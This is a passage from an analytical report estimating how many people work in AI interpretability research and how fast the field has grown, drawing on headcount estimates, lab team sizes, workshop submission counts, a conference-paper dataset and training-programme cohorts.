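The same test works for technical AI safety as a whole, because McAleese counted the field in 2022. The 2025 table gives 386 FTEs for 2022 on the first assumption and about 160 on the second. McAleese's count was 277, between the two. Growth from 2022 to 2025 would be 16% a year on the first assumption and 56% on the second.

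For interpretability, the most sensible starting point is probably McAleese's 2022 estimate of 15 FTEs at Anthropic, plus the two university groups. Those groups could have had anywhere from 2 people between them, as in the straight-line version, to their present 17. That gives 17 to 32 FTEs in 2022, and growth of 56% to 93% a year to reach 122. This range is narrower than 29% to 112% and avoids the least plausible parts of both assumptions. It still relies on a low-confidence guess about Anthropic and counts only organisations that McAleese classified under interpretability. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had interpretability researchers in 2022 and added to them more slowly, the true growth rate was lower.

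### What readers objected to

Several readers thought the 2025 figures were too low for the laboratories. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, while the table lists 30. Another was surprised that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had so few. McAleese accepted that the figures might be underestimates, because both companies had been growing fast, and added that a company could have many more people who worked on safety only some of the time. An undercount at Anthropic would affect the interpretability total a lot, since a third of the 122 FTEs are there.

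A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI made the more basic objection that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations, while plenty of safety research happens elsewhere, particularly in universities. The researcher also noted that many Chinese groups were missing, and estimated that the center had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table. McAleese agreed with the basic point. The list came from web searches, an AI research tool and visits to each organisation's website, and it wouldn't include a researcher who splits their time between safety and ordinary language model research.

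This objection is especially strong for interpretability, because so many people study the insides of models outside AI safety organisations. The figure of 122 is an approximate count under the narrow definition used earlier, but it is far too low under the middle one.

Readers also found errors that inflated the count. Apart Research, which runs research events and fellowships, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30.

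A reader pointed out that the new analysis had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the old one had fewer than 50, and that the other revisions to past years were upwards too. The reader suggested that McAleese may keep discovering people who have already been in the field for years. If so, the current count must also be missing people, and judging by past revisions, the true total would be 50–100% higher than the current count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs instead of 604.

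McAleese explained the revisions in two ways. The new list was longer, and the new analysis assumed that organisations had always been their present size. The second explanation is enough to account for the 2016 revision. If every organisation grows in a straight line from zero, as in the 2022 analysis, both lists give about 25 FTEs for 2016. The reader's main example therefore doesn't show whether people were missed.

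The argument is stronger for 2022, where the longer list made a real difference. It added the 20 or so entries that McAleese had not listed separately three years earlier, including both university groups in the interpretability table. A list made in 2028 will therefore quite likely include interpretability groups that existed in 2025 but that McAleese missed, although nobody can say how many. If interpretability were undercounted by the same 50–100%, the count of 122 would rise to about 180 to 240, which overlaps with the lower half of the adjusted range from Arb's review.

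### Larger and vaguer numbers since then

More recent estimates of the wider field are much higher, but they don't include a list of organisations. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include misuse and the concentration of power, so this group is broader than technical AI safety, and the increase from 400 doesn't show growth.

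Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organisation had commissioned newer, still unpublished estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction). For misalignment alone, Todd was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on knowing the organisations in the field. If that means at least 2,000 full-time researchers, McAleese found fewer than a third of them. More likely, Todd was thinking of people rather than full-time equivalents, and included many who work on the problem part-time or in policy.

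## Team sizes at laboratories, companies and institutes

Few employers say how many people work on their interpretability teams, and those that do often give a figure for a larger group. An employer's own figure should be more accurate than an outsider's guess, so even a few figures from employers, with dates, would help considerably in checking McAleese's interpretability total.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team is the best documented. It hired 10 people during 2023 and had 17 members in April 2024. At that time, Anthropic expected to keep growing the team "substantially, both this year and into 2025".

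Anthropic didn't give the team's size at the start of 2023, so a growth rate based on these figures could be off by a factor of two or three, even though the number of hires is exact. If nobody left and the ten hires were the only arrivals, the team began with seven people and grew by about 100% a year. If three people left, it began with ten and grew by about 50% a year. The team also kept hiring in early 2024, and each extra arrival implies a smaller starting team. With two extra arrivals and no departures, it began with five people and grew by about 150% a year.

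Interpretability teams can also grow when employees transfer from elsewhere in the company. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Emmanuel Ameisen describes working on Anthropic's commercial models before switching to interpretability. Anthropic doesn't say whether its ten hires include such transfers.

The 17 members may not all have been full-time researchers. In April 2024 the team was setting up a working group on models that are easier to interpret. The group was partly in the company's pretraining team, and its members would sometimes work on projects for both teams. Ameisen also mentions colleagues with long experience in data visualisation, who build the tools that researchers use to draw their diagrams. The narrow definition includes them, but a strict count of researchers might not.

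Later evidence is vaguer. Ameisen told Latent Space that Anthropic had put "tens of people" into its research on tracing circuits. The remark was offhand and could mean 20 people or 60, possibly including some from other teams. In an undated job advert, Anthropic says it is "actively growing" its team of research engineers and scientists, but gives no number.

McAleese's figure of 40 for 2025 is the later figure readers are most likely to see, but it is a guess that seems to include safety staff from other teams. It probably doesn't count the same group as the earlier figure of 17, so comparing the two would misleadingly suggest that the team grew by 135% in little more than a year. The 40 doesn't belong in a total of documented team sizes.

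### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published growth rates for a team that includes interpretability as a subteam but is much larger. The team works on severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 before publication.

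When a reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* on the discussion site LessWrong asked how large the team was, one author replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one draws the boundaries. Even the higher figure left out people at the company who worked on the safety of current products.

Combined, the two growth rates mean the team grew by a factor of 1.9 (1.39 × 1.37) in about 20 months, or around 47% a year. It therefore had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical AI safety reflects only new organisations, so it excludes hiring by existing ones.

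The 30–50 range also supports the complaint that McAleese's figure of 30 for Google DeepMind was too low. A team that had 30 to 50 people in 2024 and was still growing would have had more than 30 by 2025, wherever one drew the team's boundary.

There is less evidence about the size of the interpretability subteam. A 2025 research update from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has eight authors, or seven without Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team. Around the same time, Google DeepMind advertised a job in a new applied interpretability group within Neel Nanda's team, which would use knowledge of a model's internals to make the company's products safer. The group would start with Arthur Conmy and the new recruit. The recruit could expect to spend half the time on new research and half on implementing existing methods, and so would add one person to the headcount but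 perhaps only 0.5 FTE of research.

Nanda's team is only part of Google DeepMind's interpretability staff. The same advert mentions other interpretability teams at the company, which had worked on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

For 2026, the company has published hiring plans but no headcount. In July, Shah and Farquhar described the interpretability team's work but not its size. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) announced openings in all the areas the safety team works on, presumably including interpretability. They don't say how many people they want to hire or whether any would replace staff who had left.

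### OpenAI, Goodfire and smaller groups

OpenAI has an interpretability team. Dan Mossing leads it, and the company was looking for another member in March 2026, according to a copy of the job advert, *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026). The advert doesn't give the team's size.

OpenAI's total headcount is no help in estimating the size of its interpretability team. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart for the news site The Information, puts the company at roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies. If that still held for OpenAI, it would have fewer than 225 safety staff. Arb lists interpretability as one of six existing groups within OpenAI's Safety Systems division, and the company also has other safety teams. The limit of 225 covers all of these groups, so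 the interpretability team could have five people or fifty.

Headcount is a more useful measure for Goodfire, since interpretability is its whole business. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies, listed 40 Goodfire employees around June 2026. Of the company's 23 job openings at the time, 13 were in marketing, sales, business operations and personnel, and four were in software engineering. If existing staff were divided the same way, about 17 of the 40 would work on research or engineering. The true number is probably higher, because research companies tend to hire researchers before sales staff. At most 40 Goodfire employees could have been working on interpretability at that point, and some of them surely did other work.

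Simplify, a job board, lists Goodfire as having 51 to 200 employees. Its page mentions a product launch on 9 October 2026, so it is at least a few months newer than the figure of 40. Hiring could explain the difference, since filling all 23 openings would have brought Goodfire to 63 employees. Neither figure comes from the company or separates researchers from other staff, so neither belongs in a total of interpretability researchers.

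Some of Goodfire's technical staff may count only under the wide definition. According to Simplify, a Goodfire system has scored 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a medical database. People who use interpretability tools to study genetics count only under that definition, just as the biologist in the earlier example does.

McAleese's 2025 estimates for Transluce, David Bau's university group, Timaeus and Simplex range from 15 FTEs down to 2, and EleutherAI's interpretability team has three people. One or two people make a visible difference to groups this small, and a single departure would halve Simplex. A university group also loses people routinely as students graduate, so its size depends on when it is counted.

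| Organisation | Date | Figure | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | 10 hires | Interpretability team | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | April 2024 | 17 | Interpretability team | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Tens of people" | Everyone put into circuit-tracing research | Latent Space |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30–50 | Whole AGI safety team | *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* |
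| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 8 | Authors of one interpretability update | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 2 | Planned starting size of the applied group | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | About 4,500 | Whole company | Palazzolo |
| Goodfire | About June 2026 | 40 | Whole company | TrueUp |
| Goodfire | October 2026 or later | 51–200 | Whole company | Simplify |

Anthropic's 17 is the only stated headcount in the table for an established interpretability team. Adding up the column would not give a meaningful total, because the figures mix hires, authors and sales staff from different years.

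### Author lists as a substitute

When an organisation doesn't publish a team's size, counting the authors on its papers can give too low a figure. Anthropic's April 2024 bulletin allows a rare test of this, because it gives the team's size and also names who wrote each item. The team had 17 people, but only 13 different names appear across the items, so an author count would have missed four people, or 24%. A count from a single paper would probably have missed more, since the bulletin collected short notes from across the team.

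Author lists can also overstate the size of a team. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, has authors from more than ten organisations, including Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Harvard and MIT. Sharkey was at Apollo, so someone could mistakenly count every author as Apollo staff. Sorting the authors by employer prevents this mistake but doesn't show how much time each person spent on interpretability.

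Google DeepMind's AGI safety team advised more than 70 pieces of external work between mid-2024 and mid-2026, according to Shah and Farquhar. Papers from these projects can list one or two Google DeepMind employees among several people who work elsewhere, so counting every author as staff would make the team look much larger than it is.

The two errors go in opposite directions, so an author count can come close to the right number by accident. Author lists are more useful as a source of names to check against a staff page.

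### Moves, splits and new names

Even accurate counts of team sizes could mislead about the field's growth, because people move between teams. Nanda, for example, worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind. In a count of Google DeepMind's team alone, that move would appear as growth, although Nanda was already in the field.

A change of leadership reveals little about a team's size. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about joining the team as an individual researcher a few months before its lead stepped down. Nanda then took over. This changed the number of researchers only if the previous lead left, and a lead can step down without leaving.

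Goodfire has also recruited from established laboratories. *Announcing our $50M Series A* describes a team of interpretability researchers and start-up managers from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If three researchers left Google DeepMind for Goodfire and three newcomers to the field replaced them, Goodfire and the field would each grow by three, but the newcomers would be at Google DeepMind, whose team would stay the same size.

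Some researchers come from other fields, which adds to the number of people in this one. Mossing, for example, was a neuroscientist before working on AI, according to MATS. Others come from projects that laboratories supervise but don't staff. Farquhar and Shah write that many people their team has advised now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most of them were never Google DeepMind employees, so their new jobs don't reduce its headcount.

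Reorganisations can also make a team disappear from the records while its members carry on as before. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew out of two older teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, so a researcher tracking the size of the "Alignment team" each year would find that it had vanished. The company's interpretability group has changed less. It called itself the mechanistic interpretability team in 2025, and Nanda still led it in July 2026, when Shah and Farquhar described its work under the heading "Language Model Interpretability".

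Anthropic may have split its interpretability team. Jack Lindsey wrote several items in the team's bulletin in April 2024, but Arb Research's 2025 review lists Lindsey as head of a separate team called Model Psychiatry, while Chris Olah heads Interpretability. If other members moved with Lindsey, a count of the Interpretability team would fall even if all of them still studied the insides of models. Counting both teams could overstate the total by including people hired for work that isn't interpretability. A fair comparison with the 2024 count of 17 would require information about what each person on both teams does.

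### Concentration in a few employers

In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were 50 full-time interpretability positions. Its own 17 people were 34% of that total, or 28% to 43% if the true total was between 40 and 60. Adding the seven people on Google DeepMind's author list brings the two companies to 24, or about half of the estimated 50. This share is rough because the author list is from 2025 and may be incomplete. In McAleese's 2025 list, the two largest employers, Anthropic and Goodfire, have 57% of the full-time equivalent staff in interpretability.

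Because the field has so few employers, one company's hiring can account for much of its growth. If all ten people Anthropic hired in 2023 were new to the field and still there the following April, they increased the total by a quarter, from 40 to 50. If they all came from other interpretability teams that didn't replace them, the hiring didn't change the total.

Anthropic's plans for the following year could have had an even larger effect. If it had doubled its team by hiring 17 people, and all other teams had stayed the same size, the field would have grown 34%, from 50 positions to 67. If five of those 17 had come from other teams in the field that didn't replace them, it would have grown 24%.

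Large companies dominate the market for paid interpretability jobs far more than they dominate the wider research community. In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability had grown to "a couple of hundred people", which probably includes students and others without full-time jobs. Ten hires would equal about 5% of that number. A reliable 2026 headcount from Anthropic would probably improve a count of paid jobs more than a careful search for more two-person groups would.

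Investors can also change the total. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, according to TrueUp. If a researcher costs $1 million a year including computing, an invented but plausible figure, that would pay for 50 researchers for three years. Anthropic estimated that the whole field had 50 in 2024. Goodfire won't spend all of the money on researchers, since it is also hiring for marketing and sales.

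## Paper counts and workshop submissions

Lists of AI safety organisations leave out many academics. Counting papers should pick up people McAleese's method misses, because academics publish papers and conferences keep records of them. But one researcher may publish five papers in a year and another none, so the number of papers can rise without anyone joining the field.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

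The most useful series of submission counts comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a one-day event held at ICML in July 2024, NeurIPS in December 2025 and ICML in July 2026. Researchers submitted 143 papers to the first workshop, 320 to the second and 801 to the third. Submissions more than doubled each time, but the gap between workshops was much shorter the second time, so the growth rates below account for the time between submission deadlines.

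| Edition | Deadline | Submissions | Annual growth since the previous edition | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 143 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 320 | 92% | 13 months |
| ICML 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 801 | 265% | 6 months |

Over the whole period, submissions grew by 143% a year, doubling about every nine months. The 265% figure covers only eight and a half months, so it is a poor guide to future growth. At that rate, the workshop would get about 2,900 submissions by May 2027, nearly as many as ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, got in 2022.

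The workshop series started in 2024, although people had been doing this work for years. Neel Nanda, who helped organise the first edition, called it a lagging indicator of the subject's acceptance as an academic field. Many of the first people to submit papers were presumably already in the field but previously had no workshop of this kind.

The submission rules also changed. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the announcement for the latest edition, welcomed papers already accepted for ICML's main conference. Some of the 801 submissions would therefore have been ineligible two years earlier, and the organisers had also broadened their description of the subject by then. Adding workshop papers to conference papers would count some work twice, because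 some papers appear in both.

Part of the growth is unrelated to interpretability, because interest in ICML workshops of all kinds was rising quickly. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier, and chose 44.

Acceptances are harder to compare across editions. The 2024 organisers accepted 93 papers, or 65% of those submitted. In 2026 the venue had room for roughly 200 posters, and the organisers accepted further papers as virtual posters to avoid rejecting good work for lack of space. The number of in-person posters in 2026 therefore mostly reflects the size of the venue, while the total number of acceptances includes virtual posters, a category the workshop didn't have in 2024.

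Workshop attendance is only a rough guide to the number of interpretability researchers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put it at over 600 for the NeurIPS 2025 edition, but audiences include people who are merely curious. The 2024 organisers invited people without any research experience, and anyone with a ticket for ICML's workshops could attend. The 2025 figure also probably leaves out some interpretability researchers, because NeurIPS held a workshop on interpreting cognition in neural networks and another on the geometry of their representations on the same day.

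Before NeurIPS 2025, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also invited researchers in the field to add themselves to a public directory so that they could arrange meetings. The directory lists people instead of papers, so someone with several papers is counted only once. But it was voluntary and only for people going to the conference, so its total would be a minimum for the number of researchers in the field.

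### Submissions written by AI

The 2026 program chairs think AI tools probably contributed significantly to the recent growth. They read hundreds of abstracts, and often read one three times without understanding its claims. They then ran every submission through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a piece of text. Pangram assesses only writing style, so it can't detect whether a model also ran the experiments, and it could flag sound research by someone who used a model to improve their English.

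AI-written text had become more common since 2024 and was most common in rejected papers. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written. Before review, the chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references.

Single-author papers also rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. These papers had more AI-written text than average, as did papers by people who were first author on several submissions. The rise in single-author papers extends beyond interpretability. At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a general machine learning journal, they increased 13-fold in one year, and the journal now limits most authors who write alone to two submissions a year.

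Growth is still rapid after a harsh correction. Removing all single-author papers reduces the 2024 total from 143 to about 130. Removing them from the 2026 total, along with the 59 early rejections, leaves about 550. That is a 4.2-fold increase in just under two years, compared with 5.6-fold before the correction. The correction probably removes too much, since some people who write alone do good research, and some of the 59 rejected papers must have had a single author and so were subtracted twice. However, a paper with three authors can also be mostly the work of an AI agent.

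Counting acceptances instead wouldn't solve the problem, because reviewers use AI too. Pangram flagged at least some of the text as AI-written in half of the 2026 reviews, and all of it in 17%. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers with at least one review that appeared to be AI-written and at least one that appeared to be human. For these papers, scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the reviews that appeared to be AI-written.

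### BlackboxNLP and other venues

BlackboxNLP began much earlier, in 2018. A timeline by Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first interpretability and analysis track at a conference in the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) family to July 2020. Researchers were therefore submitting enough of this work for a large conference to give it a track in 2020, the year in which mechanistic interpretability had "a handful" of people, as Rob Wiblin recalls.

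Submission counts by conference category are also an unreliable measure of growth. When organisers create a category for interpretability, authors who would have submitted under grammar or machine learning can choose it instead, so the count jumps in the first year without any increase in research. Authors may also pick the category they think gives them the best chance of acceptance.

The eighth BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Suzhou, China, in November 2025. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers, with other kinds of submission listed separately. The abstracts in *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), edited by Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, cover a wide range of topics. One study is clearly research into a model's internals. In it, researchers changed how Gemma-2, a Google model, completes phrases beginning with "with" by scaling the output of a single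 attention head, a component that moves information between words. Another paper tests whether models reason consistently about obligations, using only their answers.

Six of the first 19 papers in the proceedings appear from their abstracts to study only what models output. If the remaining papers split the same way, about 19 of the 28 full papers would meet the middle definition, which requires research into a model's internals. The sorting is rough because several papers are borderline. On this estimate, counting every full paper at the workshop as interpretability would give a total that is too high by nearly half.

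BlackboxNLP and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop increasingly draw on the same people. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic are two of the four co-authors on a BlackboxNLP paper that presents a software library for finding circuits. Naomi Saphra was on the panel at the 2024 mechanistic workshop, and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote with Saphra about the split between the two communities, helped organise the next mechanistic workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on a mechanistic interpretability benchmark. Adding the two workshops' author counts together would therefore count many people twice.

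Other events attract researchers whom the two workshops may not reach. NEMI (2025), a Boston meeting for mechanistic interpretability in New England, included posters on image-generating models. The organisers of a workshop on vision models wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects, that existing interpretability workshops were mostly about language models. They knew of no earlier mechanistic interpretability workshop at a computer vision conference. They also thought the community studying vision was smaller, so its absence from the workshop counts probably matters less than the gaps in lists of organisations.

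### The AI Safety Research Tracker

Main conferences have stricter reviewing than workshops and a longer record. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a dataset from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those at NeurIPS 2026. Nobody could read that many papers by hand, so its developers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in three steps:

1. The model reads each title and abstract and puts the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, which means risks from advanced or misaligned systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.
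2. It assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subfields, such as interpretability or red-teaming, and scores how central safety is to the paper on a seven-point scale.
3. It goes through the full text of the safety papers to check whether a known safety organisation, training programme or funder was involved.

The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety. Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers (28%), followed by methods for training models to behave as intended, with 457.

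| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7.1 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15.3 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 41.5 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 60.7 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 83.4 |

The count of 657 papers is too low for the middle definition of interpretability, and even further below the wide one, because a paper is counted only if the model first classifies it as safety. Explainable AI belongs to a different class. A study of how a language model represents grammar could easily end up in that class or under general capabilities, even if the researchers ran the same experiments as a safety team.

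The developers acknowledge that the boundary between the classes is fuzzy and have published the model's reasoning for every paper. The model classifies each paper using only its title and abstract, so one sentence about safety could move a paper into the safety class. Each safety paper also has only one subfield, so a paper that uses a model's activations to detect deception might be counted under interpretability or under monitoring, which has 53 papers.

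The dataset leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and a large part of safety research appears only in those forms. In 2026, a newcomer to AI safety used Claude to build a broader database. It started with about 350 known papers, added safety papers that cited at least three of them, and now has close to 4,000 papers published since 2020. But a reader noticed that it had nothing from *Distill*, the online journal that published important early work on circuits. Paper counts probably miss more of the early field than of the recent one, which would make growth look faster than it was.

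### Separating conference growth from topic growth

From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers rose from 9 to 744, or 83-fold. Much of that happened because the conferences themselves grew. The number of safety papers is the number of accepted papers multiplied by the safety share, so the two growth factors also multiply:

(12,249 / 2,701) × (6.07% / 0.333%) = 4.5 × 18.2 ≈ 83

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, conference growth accounts for about a third of the rise in safety papers, and the increase in safety's share of papers accounts for about two thirds. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences grew mainly because people submitted more papers.

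The 2019 starting count of nine safety papers is very small. If the classifier missed just three that year, the true rise would be 62-fold. The 2022 count of 48 is a safer starting point. From 2022 to 2025, accepted papers rose 2.5-fold and the safety share rose 6.3-fold, so safety papers rose 15.5-fold. On a log scale, growth in accepted papers still accounts for about one third of the rise, and growth in the safety share for about two thirds.

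The total number of papers is a better measure of the field's size, because a field that keeps a constant share of a growing conference is still growing. The share is better for judging whether the topic has become more popular among machine learning researchers. Neither shows how many authors are new. The share rose from 1.5% to 4.2% between 2023 and 2024, but some of that increase could come from authors who started describing existing work in terms of safety.

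The 2026 total of 999 safety papers is 34% higher than the 2025 total of 744, but the two aren't comparable because the 2026 figure covers two conferences instead of three. If NeurIPS adds about 500 safety papers, the average for the other two, the full-year total will be around 1,500, or twice the 2025 figure.

At least 495 of the 657 interpretability papers date from 2024 to 2026. This is a minimum because the 657 is a total for all years, with no yearly figures. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest subfield from 2020 until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Interpretability therefore had less than half of the 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, or at most 52. Even if it had all 52, plus all 9 safety papers from 2019 and all 101 from 2023, the other 495 would date from 2024 to 2026.

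| Period | Accepted papers | Interpretability papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 13,341 | At most 52 | At most 0.39% |
| 2024–2026 | 33,133 | At least 495 | At least 1.49% |
| **Growth** | **2.5-fold** | **At least 9.5-fold** | **At least 3.8-fold** |

Interpretability papers thus increased at least 9.5-fold between the two periods, while the conferences grew 2.5-fold. The real increase in papers was probably considerably larger, because the calculation assumes that every safety paper in 2019 and 2023 was about interpretability.

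Interpretability doesn't seem to have grown faster than the rest of safety research since 2024. The researchers behind these three conferences published 2,113 safety papers from 2024 to 2026, and between 495 and 657 of them (23% to 31%) were about interpretability. That share is close to the 28% for all years together.

### Papers from outside the known organisations

The tracker's third step tests how much a list of safety organisations misses. Its developers searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for a set list of organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model verify every match. They could obtain the full text of 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of those 954 (16%) had a verified link to anything on the list. In 2019, five of nine papers did.

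Papers with a link to the known organisations and funders increased 30-fold over that period, from 5 to 150, while papers without one increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804, and made up most of the growth at these conferences. A headcount that starts with a list of safety organisations probably misses most of the people who wrote those 804 papers.

The 16% is slightly too low, because the developers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that gives about 17%. The figure also covers all safety research, and interpretability might differ. But the test for a link was generous in one respect, because it counted money from a tracked funder. A professor at a university that isn't on the list still counted as linked if the paper's acknowledgements included Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of AI safety research and is acknowledged in 120 papers.

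Scaling up McAleese's 122 interpretability FTEs by the same proportion (954/150) to get about 780 would be a mistake. Someone at an interpretability company may spend all year on the subject, while someone who wrote a single safety paper may have spent a few weeks on it. Company researchers also publish much of their work outside conferences. Anthropic's large interpretability team publishes on the company's website, and Anthropic's name appears on only 51 of the 2,328 safety papers across all subfields.

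An organisation's paper count depends heavily on whether you include every paper that lists it as an affiliation or only those it led. Google DeepMind is listed on 107 safety papers but led only 42 of them, since its researchers often advise outside projects. MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, led the most, with 48.

### From papers to people

Converting papers into people requires two averages, and a third to reach FTEs:

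people = papers × authors per paper / papers per author

FTEs = people × average share of working time

Papers per author is the average number of counted papers each person worked on. In these invented examples, a field publishes 100 papers in a year.

| Invented field | Authors per paper | Papers per author | People | Share of time | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teams working nearly full-time | 3 | 1.5 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
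| Large teams of occasional contributors | 6 | 1.2 | 500 | 0.1 | 50 |
| A few groups that publish a lot | 6 | 4 | 150 | 0.6 | 90 |

The same 100 papers can come from 150 people or 500, and the field with the most people has the fewest FTEs. Growth in paper counts is also an unreliable measure of growth in people. If the small teams in the first row each wrote twice as many papers, the count would rise from 100 to 200 with no new people. Coding agents could plausibly have this effect, because they can now build and run many of the experiments.

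The real numbers lead to similarly wide ranges. If interpretability made up 28% of safety papers in 2025, as it did over the whole period, there were about 210 interpretability papers that year. If each had four to six authors and each author worked on 1.2 to 2 of the papers, between 420 and 1,050 people wrote them. If those people spent 10% to 50% of their time on the subject, their work amounted to between 42 and 525 FTEs. That range includes McAleese's 122 and nearly all of the overlap-adjusted range from Arb's review, so it is too wide to favor either estimate.

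Counting distinct names would remove the need for the first two averages. The workshop's program chairs came close to this for first authors, who usually do most of the work on a machine learning paper. In 2026, about 19% of the 801 submissions, or about 152 papers, had a first author with more than one first-author submission. The other 649 each had a different first author. The 152 papers came from at most 76 people, if each submitted two, and at least 26, if each submitted six, the highest number the chairs mention. The workshop therefore had roughly 675 to 725 different first authors.

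In 2024, about 6% of the 143 submissions came from people who were first author on more than one, so there were between 135 and 138 different first authors. The number of first authors grew about fivefold in two years, only a little less than the number of submissions, so people submitting several papers each explain little of the growth in submissions.

Not all of the roughly 700 first authors in 2026 would count as interpretability researchers. The middle definition requires a tenth of a working year, about five weeks, and someone with a good coding agent can produce a workshop paper much faster. Others were already in the field in 2024 but didn't submit anything that year. Including co-authors would raise the number, since about three quarters of the submissions had at least two authors. Even if only half of the first authors met the threshold, there would be about 350 researchers before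 counting co-authors, more than the "couple of hundred people" Nanda estimated in July 2025.

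## Fellowship and training cohorts

Training programmes keep better records of individuals than conferences do, because they know who they admitted and can later ask those people where they work.

### What the programmes teach

Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists ways into AI research for people outside the usual academic and company hiring channels. Most of the listed programmes don't require a doctorate or machine learning publications.

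MATS is a full-time fellowship. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of recent applicants received, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Besides technical skill, MATS tries to teach fellows to judge which questions to investigate and when to give up on a line of research. Anthropic Fellows is also full-time and mentored, and Anthropic can hire the people it trains.

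SPAR pairs beginners with professionals for three months of remote work, at 5 to 40 hours a week. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes the program partly as a way to find out whether research is the right career. ARENA is a short coding course in which students build a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and then practise interpretability techniques such as activation patching and sparse autoencoders.

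The middle definition requires a tenth of a working year, which is 208 hours if a year is 52 weeks of 40 hours. A MATS fellow who works full-time for 12 weeks on a model's internals puts in 480 hours and so counts. Someone who does SPAR for 13 weeks at 5 hours a week puts in 65 hours, and would need to work 16 hours a week to qualify.

According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 28% of the MATS fellows in that cohort had a doctorate or were working towards one. Adding MATS fellows to the members of university groups would therefore count some people twice.

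### MATS cohorts and their interpretability share

MATS (2026) has produced 31 analyses of how it selects fellows, in addition to its reports on each cohort.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants | Share working on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20–23 | 429 | 52% of presentations |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | – | – |
| Winter 2025 | About 80 | About 40 | – | Deliberately reduced |
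| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | – | 15% of posters (11 of 71) |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | Over 50 | – | 31% of posters (17 of 54) |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 | 2,203 | 22% of the applicants whom mentors ranked (41 of 189) |

If each winter cohort is counted in the year it ended, MATS took about 153 fellows in 2024, 178 in 2025 and 207 in the first two cohorts of 2026, growth of 16% a year. The 2026 total will be higher because MATS moved to three fellowships a year and ran its first autumn cohort from September to December.

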